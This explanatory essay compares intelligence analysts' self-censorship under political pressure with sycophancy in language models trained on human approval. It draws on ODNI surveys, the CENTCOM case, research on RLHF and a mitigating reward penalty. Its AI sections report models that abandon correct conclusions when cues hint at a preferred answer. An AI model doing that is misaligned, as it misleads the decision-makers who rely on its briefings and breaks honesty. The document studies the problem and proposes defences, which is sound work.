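# Safeguards against self-censorship by intelligence analysts, and their counterparts in AI training

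## What does it mean for an analyst or an AI briefer to hold back?

Intelligence analysts interpret what a government learns from spies, satellites and intercepted messages, and write up their conclusions for the officials who act on them. An analyst self-censors when she withholds or softens a judgment because of the consequences she expects it to have for herself or for policy. She may fear losing a promotion or want to protect a policy she supports. The United States has set up several safeguards against self-censorship, including dissents printed in the assessment itself, an ombudsman who hears complaints in confidence, and written standards for analysis.

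Language models can behave in a way that looks similar. Developers train them partly on people's approval of their answers, which can make a model shift towards the view a user states or hints at, beyond what the evidence warrants. Researchers call this sycophancy. US intelligence agencies now use AI to sort reporting and help with drafts, and some machine-made products reach very senior readers, so the old worry about candour now extends to AI.

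### From a draft to a reader

*AI and expertise*, an article that a counterintelligence analyst wrote under the pen name Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as fundamentally a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and military planners cannot walk up to an enemy's missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to collect and interpret the information. Because they need analysts for judgments they cannot check themselves, they will have trouble noticing when someone has shaded one.

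The analyst usually writes a short paper that opens with a judgment, such as that a government will probably not close a strait, and gives the evidence, her confidence and the reasons she might be wrong. She does not recommend a policy. Her draft goes to a manager, who edits it or sends it back, and then to other offices and agencies that know the subject and can object to the wording. Officers call this last stage coordination. The finished paper represents an institution's view, and several people besides the analyst have shaped it.

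The two most important products here are the President's Daily Brief (PDB) and the National Intelligence Estimate. The PDB is a digest of the most consequential judgments for the president and a small circle of senior officials, and a briefer often presents it in person. Curlee (2026) writes in *What They Want to Hear* as a former PDB briefer to a vice president. An estimate is a slower, more formal written judgment coordinated among the eighteen US intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, manages the estimates.

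The order in which people review a draft can change. In 2025 the then director, Tulsi Gabbard, moved the council and the PDB staff from CIA headquarters to her own office's building. The legal forum Just Security also describes a new review group that reportedly examines sensitive assessments before formal coordination begins. The CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments that same year, according to officials in *‘Little lily pads’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In a later version of that report, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, an official says the CIA has since resumed co-authoring some of them.

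Edits can also be legitimate, since managers catch weak sources and other agencies sometimes know better. Analysts need to be close enough to policymakers to know which questions matter, but that closeness also gives policymakers influence over them. Curlee contrasts the views of Sherman Kent and Robert Gates on this. Kent, the founder of modern US analysis, wanted distance for the sake of objectivity, while Gates, a later CIA director, warned that detached analysis goes unread.

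### Four ways to lose a judgment

A judgment can fail to reach its reader because a superior changes it, its author softens it, someone leaves it out, or nobody investigates the question.

Curlee gives a clear example of a superior changing an analyst's work. In Baghdad in March 2005, she had a graph showing that attacks were rising. An hour before he was due to speak to the president, a general took her seat, deleted the graph from her laptop and told her to print the result. She also cites the 1967 dispute over enemy numbers in Vietnam, when General William Westmoreland reduced the estimates over the objections of Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst. This is politicization, the bending of analysis towards a policy or political preference, but it is not self-censorship, because Adams had put his judgment forward and someone else overrode it. Curlee thinks this form of politicization is the easiest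 to recognise and perhaps the rarest. Her own case fits the category a little less neatly, because she printed the pages and kept quiet after the general deleted the graph, and she plainly holds that against herself.

Authors soften their own judgments when they change "probably" to "possibly" or move a conclusion from the first sentence to a caveat on the second page. They may do this without being ordered to, because a reader can signal the welcome answer by asking the same question again or by choosing who gets access. Curlee counts the pressure on estimates of Soviet weapons under Presidents Nixon and Ford as pressure of this kind, although it pushed analysts to make their judgments harder, which is the same fault in the other direction. She adds that people who give in can tell themselves that they were merely persuaded, and some of them may be right. Self-censorship requires that the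 author still hold the stronger judgment, so an analyst who has really changed her mind under repeated questioning is not self-censoring, even though she may write exactly the same words as one who is.

An analyst or AI briefer can leave out a judgment without writing anything false. In September 2020, Bertrand and Lippman (2020) reported for Politico that the CIA's director, Gina Haspel, had become extremely cautious about which papers on Russia went to President Trump, who had a reputation for erupting at bad news about Moscow. The nine current and former officials they cited feared that intelligence was being suppressed, but their fear doesn't prove it was. Haspel often disagreed with her Russia analysts and may have thought some of their papers were poor. If the fear was justified, the analysts had been candid and the agency's head was the one holding back. Self-censorship can therefore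 occur at any stage between the analyst and the reader, and protecting only the most junior person is not enough to prevent it.

Holding back is hardest to detect when an analyst never investigates a question, because there is no draft to find. Two former officials and one serving official told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. They did not say which topics. An analyst in that position can work on something else because she suspects where the evidence would lead, before she has formed a judgment to withhold.

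A missing paper proves little by itself, though, because it counts as self-censorship only if analysts held back because of the consequences they expected. Five current and former officials told Reuters that none of the council's recent assessments had focused on the war with Iran, but Reuters also reported that the council had lost staff and its main contributor. An official at the director's office disputed that output had slowed, saying it had stayed close to "historic trendlines".

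The risk to analysts is real. Early in 2025 the White House asked the NIC whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. The council concluded that it had not. Gabbard's chief of staff pressed the acting chair to "rethink" the finding, but the chair held firm. In May, within days of the assessment's public release, Gabbard fired him and his deputy. Her side said the dismissed officials were the ones who had done the politicizing, and her deputy chief of staff called them "Biden holdovers". Curlee, who sent the council its question and who says the administration later fired her from the National Security Council for being transgender, is not a neutral witness. But she is not the only source for the sequence of finding, pressure and dismissal. Whatever the motive, colleagues who watched it could see that an unwelcome finding might lead to dismissal.

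### How a language model learns from approval

A language model starts as a very large network of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have it repeatedly predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. The resulting system continues text fluently but does not yet answer questions reliably, because a question on the internet may well be followed by another question.

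So developers next tune the model on examples of good responses to a range of requests, which people write or select. Training continues in the same way on this smaller, cleaner set until the model's answers resemble the examples.

Human approval enters the training after that. The model produces two or more answers to one request, and a person marks the best. Asking people to judge every answer would be far too slow, so developers use a large collection of these choices to train another network, the reward model, which estimates as a single number how highly the raters would have thought of an answer to a given request. The main model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Current systems also use other sources of reward, such as programs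 that check arithmetic or code, but a program cannot check in this way whether a minister's sanctions are working.

The reward model scores true answers higher only to the extent that the raters recognised truth and preferred it. Suppose the request shows that its writer believes in the sanctions, and raters compare an answer that smoothly agrees with one that correctly calls the evidence poor. If they favour the first even slightly, training passes that preference to the reward model and then to the main model. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) argues that if evaluators sometimes prefer answers that match their expectations, training may reward responsiveness to unstated preferences. The strength of the effect depends on the raters and on some mathematics that needs separate treatment.

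### What AI briefers do at present

An AI briefer is an AI system that selects, summarises or assesses information for a decision-maker. Agencies seldom use the term, but their officials have described a good deal of work that fits it, mostly in speeches to industry audiences, where they have an incentive to sound ambitious.

Selection is the most established use. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), its director at the time, described AI sifting through millions of detections a day. Systems that spot objects in images generally learn from labelled pictures rather than from people's approval, so sycophancy is a smaller concern there. Whitworth also mentioned that the agency was starting to train the best industry models on its own reporting. This is more relevant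 here, because a model trained on an agency's past papers can pick up their habits of caution, including any that analysts adopted out of fear.

Some NGA products go out with no human involvement. They are labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and carry a small matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image or only sent out the result. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported in 2025 that Whitworth named the president among the readers who need to know this. The label is useful because it discloses that a machine did the work, but readers can't tell from it whether the machine's account leans toward their own views.

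The CIA has gone further into drafting. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. He said they would not do the thinking. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also reports him saying that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described that report as involving no people, while the event's host, the Special Competitive Studies Project, called it "AI-assisted" in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. This difference matters because an analyst who reviews a draft can restore what it left out, if she knows the material well enough to notice the omission. At the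 same event Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, argued for keeping a human in the loop so that unrefined output does not reach policymakers.

Pressure to adopt these tools has come from the president and senior officials. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo told the FBI and the national intelligence director's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, the CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), said that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, and that people would still make the choices. In September the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief promised that tasks of days or weeks would go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).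 That speed somewhat weakens Ratcliffe's assurance, because an official who reads only what the software has selected chooses from a narrower set of facts than he may realise.

### Where the comparison starts

The reason to compare analysts with models is that, in both cases, the person who receives a judgment also influences the reward for it. A president can dismiss an intelligence chief, and a policymaker can stop inviting a briefer they find tiresome. The people who rate a model's answers collectively decide which kinds of answer it will give more often.

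The likeness between an analyst and an AI briefer is loose. An analyst adjusts to a particular superior whose temper she has had time to study. The official reading an AI briefing usually hasn't rated any of the model's answers. Hired raters did that months earlier, on other subjects, and any general tendency to please that the model learned came from them. Its actual readers shape it in the same way only if a developer or an agency goes on to train it on their reactions, for example through approval buttons.

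An analyst who holds back has a view and fears a penalty for stating it. A model has no career, and its answers can shift toward what the reader wants to hear even if it feels no fear. It also may not be withholding a view, because the agreeable answer may be the only one it formed.

Allen and Peterson offer a way to study whether models bend their conclusions toward a desired outcome, without settling what, if anything, a model believes. They define integrity as the stability of a conclusion when the data and the question stay the same and only irrelevant cues about the desired outcome change. They invented price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger, so that they knew the true effect in advance. They then gave the analysis to fourteen models with and without such cues. The models most likely to get the right answer under neutral wording were "often", in the paper's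 own qualifier, the most likely to abandon it when the wording hinted at a preferred result. This is a working paper about simulated hospital prices, and its findings may not carry over to an intelligence brief on Iran.

People can also go astray without fear. Allen and Peterson recount an experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues in which twenty-nine research teams analysed the same dataset with little at stake for their careers. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight reduction in the odds, to 2.93, nearly a tripling. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread. Nobody knew the true answer, so some of the disagreement may have been reasonable.

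Whether a model has a view to hold back matters for the design of safeguards, because most protections for analysts assume that the analyst has already formed a candid judgment and will state it if doing so is made safer. A model may have no such judgment. Yet the hospital models that gave way to a hint had often reached the right conclusion without it, so they could produce the candid answer, whether or not that ability counts as having a view.

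## How often do analysts hold back, and what makes them do it?

Nobody can count the judgments that analysts keep to themselves. The closest substitute is the Analytic Objectivity and Process Survey, in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) asks analysts, their managers and support staff across the US intelligence agencies whether they have seen interference with their analysis. ODNI has run the survey almost every year since 2006, but for a long time outsiders saw little of the results. The legal group Protect Democracy announced in *National Security Experts Sue to Obtain Results of Intelligence Community Surveys* (2020) that it was suing for them on behalf of two editors of the website Lawfare. ODNI later released agency-by-agency files that bear a civil case number from that year, so the suit probably led to their release.

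### The community survey

In 2022 ODNI asked whether respondents had, in the past year, experienced "distortion and/or suppression of analysis in violation of ICD 203", the directive that sets the standards for US analysis. Across the intelligence community, 18% said yes. Of those, 6% said it happened daily and another 30% weekly or monthly, so roughly one in fifteen of all respondents reported experiencing it at least monthly. Most of the rest said it happened occasionally, and about a quarter had experienced it only once or twice. 66% had sought help.

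About 87% of the same people felt able to uphold the standards, and 83% said their agency encouraged them to raise concerns.

ODNI also asked respondents about their experience with the President's Daily Brief. Of those who rated it, 64% were satisfied, 29% called it mixed and 7% unsatisfactory. Only the last two groups had to name the main problem. Their most common answer, at 24%, was pressure to reach consensus, which included suppressing dissent or alternative explanations. Fewer, 15%, chose efforts to distort or suppress analysis because of considerations about the consumer, meaning the official who would read it, and 10% chose pressure to keep to the existing view. Of everyone who rated the brief, only about 9% chose pressure to reach consensus and about 5% chose considerations about the consumer.

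ODNI's released files for the Treasury, the Energy Department, the State Department's intelligence bureau and US Central Command give some idea of where the pressure came from. In 2022, 37 people in those files identified the main source of their worst experience. Nineteen blamed someone in their own organisation, usually a manager, a reviewer or a senior executive. Fourteen blamed an intelligence professional at another agency, though some of them may simply have lost an argument during coordination.

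### What the 18% does and does not measure

ODNI has changed the question several times, which makes trends hard to read. In ODNI's file for the State Department's bureau, the share answering yes rose from 4% in 2010 to 21% in 2017, then fell to 11% in 2018. ODNI marked a change of wording in 2018, so the fall may not reflect a real improvement. In 2019 it added an answer for people who suspected distortion but were not sure, and in 2021 it reworded the question again. Respondents previously had to say whether anyone had attempted to distort their work, but since 2021 they have had to say whether they experienced distortion that broke the directive. A failed attempt counts under the old wording but may not under the new one, and respondents must now also make something close to a legal judgment.

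Response is voluntary, and response rates vary a good deal. The community figures for 2022 come from a copy of the questionnaire on which someone wrote the Office of Naval Intelligence's results beside them. That copy also bears the note "125/1007" and a margin of error of 8%. The 1,007 appears to be the naval office's own workforce, of whom 125 replied, rather than the size of the community sample. The margin of error is consistent with this reading. For 125 people drawn at random from a very large group, the usual 95% margin is 0.98/√125, or 8.8 percentage points, and adjusting for a group of only 1,007 reduces it to 8.2. The naval counts elsewhere on the form, such as 12 of 113 reporting distortion, are also consistent with 125 replies.

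About one in eight people responded at the naval office, compared with about half at the State Department's bureau. A margin of error accounts only for chance in who is sampled, not for people choosing whether to reply. That choice could bias the result in either direction, since analysts might reply because they have a grievance or stay silent because they are afraid.

Rates for single agencies also vary widely and are based on small numbers of people. In ODNI's file for Central Command, 4 of 55 people (7%) reported distortion in 2021 and 9 of 39 (23%) did in 2022. In its file for Africa Command, 8 of 109 (7%) did in 2022.

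The more serious problem is that ODNI asks what happened to people's analysis. An analyst who drops a topic because she can guess how her superiors would receive it has no distorted paper to report, and can truthfully answer no. Another analyst may answer yes about an edit that was perfectly fair. The 18% therefore doesn't measure self-censorship, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Among the 2022 answers, the closest to omission was that someone had discouraged work on a topic without sufficient reason. Only one of the 38 people in the four files who described their worst experience chose it, and it applies only when someone else did the discouraging.

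### Why people did not ask for help

The survey has more direct evidence of motive from people who had experienced distortion but had not told anyone who might help. Each gave one main reason for not doing so. The numbers in each file are tiny, so the table adds up the four files.

| Main reason for not seeking help | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about retribution | 2 | 2 |
| Rank, tenure or another power imbalance | 4 | 1 |
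| Belief that nothing would change | 1 | 4 |
| Lack of time | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 10 |

Of these nineteen answers, nine concern retribution or power and five concern futility. An analyst who expects speaking up to change nothing may stay quiet even when she is safe, so making it safer to speak would do little for her.

The reasons also differ by agency. At the Treasury, five people sought help in 2021 but did not go to the ombudsman, and all five cited retribution. At the State Department's bureau, nobody cited retribution in either year, and lack of time was the most common reason for not seeking help. In ODNI's Energy Department file, the two people who did not seek help in 2021 both cited a power imbalance, while the only one in 2022 cited retribution. Nineteen answers cannot establish how common fear is across the intelligence community, but they show that some analysts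 feared reprisal well before the dismissals of 2025, and that fear was only one of several reasons for silence.

### Central Command, 2014 to 2015

The survey's most alarming result came from US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military headquarters for operations in the Middle East. From 2014, its intelligence staff were assessing a war against Islamic State that their own commander was running, so every report on the war's progress was indirectly an assessment of his performance.

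In May 2015 an analyst at CENTCOM formally complained that senior intelligence officers were altering assessments to make progress look better than it was. ODNI ran its survey that autumn, and 125 of the command's analysts and managers replied. Forty percent said that someone had tried to distort or suppress their analysis in the past year. *U.S. Mideast intelligence analysts fear superiors distorting findings*, a Reuters report (Ali, 2016), compared this with "an average of 13 percent" but did not say what that average covered. It is often taken as the average for the intelligence community, but the report's other comparison was with the eight other military commands. There, an average of 72% of respondents were confident that their managers were not deliberately distorting or suppressing analysis, compared with 36% at CENTCOM.

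Sources differ on what a third figure, 65%, measures. The Intercept (2024) described it as the share of respondents who believed their analysis had been suppressed or distorted, whether through editorial disagreement, politics or a clash with an existing view. That is hard to reconcile with the 40%. Ali reported instead that 65% said "politicization" was an issue when ODNI asked about distortion. The two numbers would be consistent if the 65% applies only to people who had already answered yes, in which case about 26% of all respondents blamed politicization. This is a guess about how ODNI built the question, so the 40% is safer to use.

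The House Joint Task Force (2016), made up of three Republican members, investigated the complaint. It found that CENTCOM's assessments of four campaigns in Iraq were consistently more positive than those of other agencies. CENTCOM's assessments were also more optimistic than its own senior analysts were, and typically more so than events warranted. The senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee separately criticised CENTCOM's process as too insular.

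The task force described how this came about, and much of it looks like ordinary management. The directorate's leadership changed completely in the summer of 2014, around the time Mosul fell. The new leaders edited drafts line by line. Late that year they stopped analysts from coordinating with other agencies on their own authority, and they arranged for the command's intelligence director to be told whenever an analyst wanted to dissent formally from another agency's paper. They also pressed analysts to take more account of reports from coalition units in the field. That could be sensible, since those units see things that don't appear in intercepts. But no interviewee could recall a field report that had made an assessment gloomier, and several said that drafts that conflicted with field reports got a harder review than drafts that agreed with them. A manager can defend each edit separately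 and still produce a biased set of papers if only the unwelcome drafts get extra scrutiny.

Leaders also "softened" judgments by adding uncertainty about what might happen. This is hard to detect from outside, because good analysts also express uncertainty.

Most of this was superiors overriding analysts, and there is less evidence of analysts censoring themselves. The task force concluded that constant editing had "chilled analytic dissent", and it reported that senior leaders reacted strongly negatively to bad news. Of 71 written comments in the survey, 32 directly alleged distortion to fit a positive story. Four analysts declined to be interviewed and gave no reason. The task force worried that some of them feared reprisals, and Pentagon officials sat in on the interviews.

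Some analysts, however, told the task force that the changes were a reasonable response to a crisis, and the leaders said they knew things from command meetings that their analysts did not. Officials at other agencies told Ali that White House pressure had not caused the trouble, and that CENTCOM's daily reports made up little of what reached the president. The task force interviewed only five analysts and received only some of the documents it asked for. The Pentagon's inspector general ran a larger inquiry. One of the analysts who had complained called its report a "whitewash" in BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report*.

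It seems beyond dispute that the survey gave warning of a problem and that nobody in charge acted on it. CENTCOM and ODNI had the results in December 2015. According to the task force, several senior leaders responded by questioning the survey.

### Dismissals and their audience

The firings at the NIC in May 2025 gave analysts a much clearer reason to be cautious. They stemmed from a question about Venezuela and the gang Tren de Aragua, which Homeland Security Adviser Stephen Miller asked days after the January inauguration. Curlee noticed that the question matched the legal test in the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 almost word for word. The administration wanted to use that law to deport Venezuelans, so the answer would matter in court.

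The NIC's answer undercut that plan. Gabbard denounced the finding and dismissed the acting chair and his deputy after the chair refused to reconsider it. A spokesperson quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations said she relocated the NIC "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". In August she revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. Analysts cannot work without a clearance, and Curlee calls it a livelihood that an agency can revoke almost at will.

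Dismissing one analyst can make many others hold back, and those others don't appear in any record of punishment. Researchers have to rely on interviews and surveys to learn how they reacted.

In July 2026 Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic on an annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity. The agency has not published the results, but several people described them to him. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes the opening of his article, which says the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had "gone up significantly" since Trump's return. It is fairly clear that the number rose, but not by how much, because Harris could not establish how many people had answered and gave no percentage in that opening.

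His other findings are in Al Jazeera's *قلق داخل "سي آي إيه" من تسييس التقارير الاستخباراتية في عهد ترمب*, an Arabic summary of the article. Many respondents criticised Gabbard by name and cited the Tren de Aragua firings and the revoked clearances. Most were satisfied with their direct managers, who they felt still protected the independence of their work. At CENTCOM, by contrast, analysts had complained mainly about leaders within their own directorate. If the CIA respondents are right, improving relations between analysts and their immediate managers would not address their main worry.

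The CIA's public affairs director, Liz Lyons, replied that the agency was committed to independent analysis and cited recent successful operations as evidence that it still performed well. Successful operations are some evidence of competence, but they have little bearing on whether analysts feel free to write that a policy is failing.

In November 2026, after the Democrats won the House, Representative Jim Himes announced investigations that would include whether analysts had censored themselves to avoid retaliation. Himes, who is due to chair the House intelligence committee from January, told Reuters that there was "absolutely evidence" of analysts hesitating to write on controversial topics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. He said that the 2025 community survey, which he had read, showed the workforce beginning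 to "feel very real political pressure". He was also trying to declassify other internal reports. Himes opposes the administration and the public cannot yet read these documents, so his account is a reason to look for the survey but can't yet be treated as one of its findings.

### The claim of earlier bias

The administration says it is removing bias that others introduced. Its main example is the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which CIA director John Ratcliffe reopened in 2025. He said agency heads at the time of the assessment had created "a politically charged environment that triggered an atypical analytic process". Wiggins (2025) also reports the response of the assessment's principal author, now retired, who denies that superiors interfered with the Russia findings and calls the review a political move to placate the president.

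Ratcliffe's charge has some substance. Curlee, a critic of the administration, accepts that Ratcliffe's review found real problems, including a rushed timetable and the decision to include the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified reports about Trump and Russia, over the objections of senior analysts. But a former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief notes in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that the same review found strong adherence to professional standards and did not overturn the conclusion about Russian interference. In 2026, the CIA similarly claimed to be restoring objectivity when it retracted or revised 19 older reports.

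The CENTCOM affair, which happened under President Obama, may be better evidence of earlier politicization. The Intercept reported that the scholar John Gentry also accused analysts of that period of "politicization by omission", meaning that they left subjects out of regular updates because the results might displease superiors. This is self-censorship in the strict sense, but nobody has a count of it under either Obama or Trump.

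Even if the administration is right that analysts were biased in 2016, analysts in 2026 may still be afraid. Firing people over a conclusion is also a poor way to correct bias, because it teaches their successors which conclusions are dangerous to reach, regardless of the evidence.

### How a fair-minded boss ends up with agreement

Analysts may drift towards the boss's view even when nobody is threatening them. The economist Canice Prendergast showed why in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, a 1993 paper about firms. In his model, a boss who wants the truth pays a subordinate to gather information, but she cannot see how hard he worked or, when she appraises him, whether he was right. So she judges his report by how close it comes to her own opinion, which is based on separate information. This is reasonable, because two people who have both looked into a question carefully will tend to agree.

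When a subordinate can guess what his superior thinks, he gains by shifting his report towards her likely opinion and away from his own evidence.

In an invented example, a city under siege is equally likely to fall or hold before any evidence comes in. An analyst's evidence, which is right 70% of the time, points to a fall. His boss has formed her own view from separate information that is also right 70% of the time. She will pay him $1,000 if his report matches her view.

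Suppose first that he doesn't know what she thinks. She will expect the city to fall if it is going to fall and her information is right, or if it is going to hold and her information is wrong. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so his best bet is to report a fall. He also believes the city will fall, so judging him by her own opinion does no harm in this case.

Suppose he hears from a colleague that she expects the city to hold, and such gossip is right 80% of the time. The chance that she actually expects a fall drops to (0.58 × 0.2) / (0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.8), or about 26%. He should also revise his own view, because her opinion rests on real information. He would hear this gossip 38% of the time if the city were going to fall and 62% of the time if it were going to hold, so his own estimate of a fall drops from 70% to (0.7 × 0.38) / (0.7 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.62), or about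 59%. He still thinks the city will probably fall, but his expected bonus is now higher if he says it will hold.

| How the boss awards the $1,000 | Expected bonus if he reports "fall" | Expected bonus if he reports "hold" |
|---|---|---|
| For matching her view, no gossip | $580 | $420 |
| For matching her view, after the gossip | $257 | $743 |
| For matching what happens to the city, after the gossip | $588 | $412 |

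The move from 70% to 59% is legitimate learning from someone else's evidence, but reporting "hold" while still believing a fall is more likely is self-censorship. A reader who sees only the final report cannot tell whether he changed his mind because of the gossip or only learned from it which report would be rewarded. Curlee noticed the same ambiguity in analysts who give in to pressure.

The gossip also removes his reason to do the research. Without it, an analyst who does no work has a 50% chance of matching the boss, and one who studies the question has a 58% chance, so studying is worth $80 to him. With it, he can repeat what he heard and match her 80% of the time. Studying the question wouldn't improve his chances, because in this example the gossip always outweighs his evidence when he decides what to write, so he might not study it at all.

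In Prendergast's own model, the subordinate also chooses how hard to work, and he reports a number rather than a yes or no. His boss can get honest reports by making his pay depend less on the appraisal, but then he has less reason to work hard. Prendergast offered this trade-off between honesty and effort as one explanation for why firms often tie pay only weakly to performance. Paying for accuracy would avoid the dilemma in the third row of my example, but the appraisal usually happens long before the outcome is known, and many intelligence questions never get a clear answer.

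One piece of evidence from CENTCOM fits this account. The task force compared the command's reports on Islamic State for its senior leaders with similar reports that the commander was unlikely to see, and found that those for the leaders were generally more positive. Analysts who knew the commander's view could have caused this difference by writing towards it, but senior editors could equally have caused it by making heavier edits to the reports he would read. The task force's findings do not distinguish between these explanations.

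The Tren de Aragua case fits Prendergast's model less well. In the model, the boss wants the truth but misjudges who is telling it, whereas a White House with a legal case to defend may want a particular answer. The analyst's calculation is much the same, though, whether he is guessing what his superior believes or what she wants to hear. Even without fear, a reward for agreement and a clue to her opinion are enough to sway him.

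## Does training on approval teach an AI briefer to hold back?

Training on approval gives a language model a reward that may favour agreement, and many requests contain a clue to what the user thinks. These are the two things that sway the subordinate in Prendergast's model. One can prove exactly when this combination makes a model more agreeable, but recent measurements suggest that much of the tendency to agree is present before developers train on anyone's preferences.

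### How a slight preference becomes a large shift

Developers want the model to earn a high reward, but they also want it to stay near its starting point, because a model that drifts too far tends to find answers that score well only through flaws in the reward model. They usually balance the two by maximising

average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The larger β is, the less the reward can shift the model from where it began.

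Suppose a reader holds a mistaken view, and the model can either agree with it or correct it. It starts out agreeing with probability p₀, and training changes this to p. If agreement earns a reward of r₁ and correction earns r₀, the quantity to maximise is

p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀ − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp((r₁ − r₀)/β).

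Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp((r₁ − r₀)/β). With more than two possible answers, each answer's trained probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β).

A model that agrees 30% of the time before training has odds of agreeing of 3 to 7. If agreement has a reward advantage of 0.5 and β is 0.25, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, and the model then agrees about 76% of the time. The table shows the results for other values of β and for a model that almost never agreed before training.

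| β | Agreement after training, from 30% | Agreement after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |

A mild preference among raters is enough to produce an advantage of 0.5. Developers commonly turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. An advantage of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeable answer 62% of the time. At a β of 0.25, the model ends up giving the agreeable answer more often than its raters chose it.

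### When approval makes a model more agreeable

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the conditions for any mixture of answers. They define β the other way up, so that a larger value means more pressure, but the formulas here keep to the convention above. For a request that contains a false belief, they prove that

change in agreement = p₀(1 − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

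where m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) among the agreeing answers the starting model would give, m₀ is the same average among its corrections, and Z is the average over all its answers. In the example this comes to 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 1)/2.92, or 0.46, which is the rise from 30% to 76%. Agreement grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p₀(1 − p₀) is tiny for a model that is already sure of the right answer, which is why the model that started at 1% moves so little until β becomes very small.

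When training pressure is weak, the condition simplifies, and agreement grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. Under strong pressure, the average can be misleading because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose every correction earns 0, nine in ten agreeing answers earn −0.2, and the tenth, which is beautifully written, earns 0.8. Agreeing answers then earn less on average than corrections. With β at 1, training lowers agreement slightly, from 30% to 29%. With β at 0.25, the same rewards raise it from 30% to 55%, although a developer who checked only average scores would expect it to fall.

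Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward for agreement back to raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers. If the reward model can represent those choices exactly, agreement earns the higher average reward when the log-odds of choosing it, averaged over these comparisons, are positive. Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is extreme. The average log-odds are then about −0.1, so agreement earns less. A real reward model fits its raters imperfectly, and in that case the result holds only if their bias toward agreement is large enough to outweigh the fitting error.

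The same logic applies to best-of-N selection, in which software draws several answers from a model and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. If answers that agree with the user tend to score highest, the user will see agreement more often. An agency could cause this shift without training the model, by adding a filter that picks the draft readers are most likely to approve.

Raters who favour agreement with a false belief may find it kinder, or they may share the belief. If shared belief matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. It would apply to an official whose approval button feeds back into training, because the official both makes the requests and rates the answers.

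Their experiments used factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong guess or an objection to the model's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. When they applied best-of-N selection to new answers, sycophancy rose with N on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Approval training should therefore make a model less sycophantic on most of the questions, because the reward favoured correction there.

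### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, in which the trainer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a reader's false belief. The penalty should be β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that number is negative. In the simple example it is 0.5, which cancels the whole advantage and leaves the model agreeing 30% of the time, as it did before. In the example with the one beautifully written answer, it is about 0.26. They prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the result of ordinary training, among all models that agree no more than the starting model did. A version that needs less computation uses one penalty for all requests and holds agreement to its old level only on average.

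The proof does not show that the penalty cures sycophancy, because the model keeps whatever tendency to agree it had at the start. The paper also does not test the penalty in training. It cites an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

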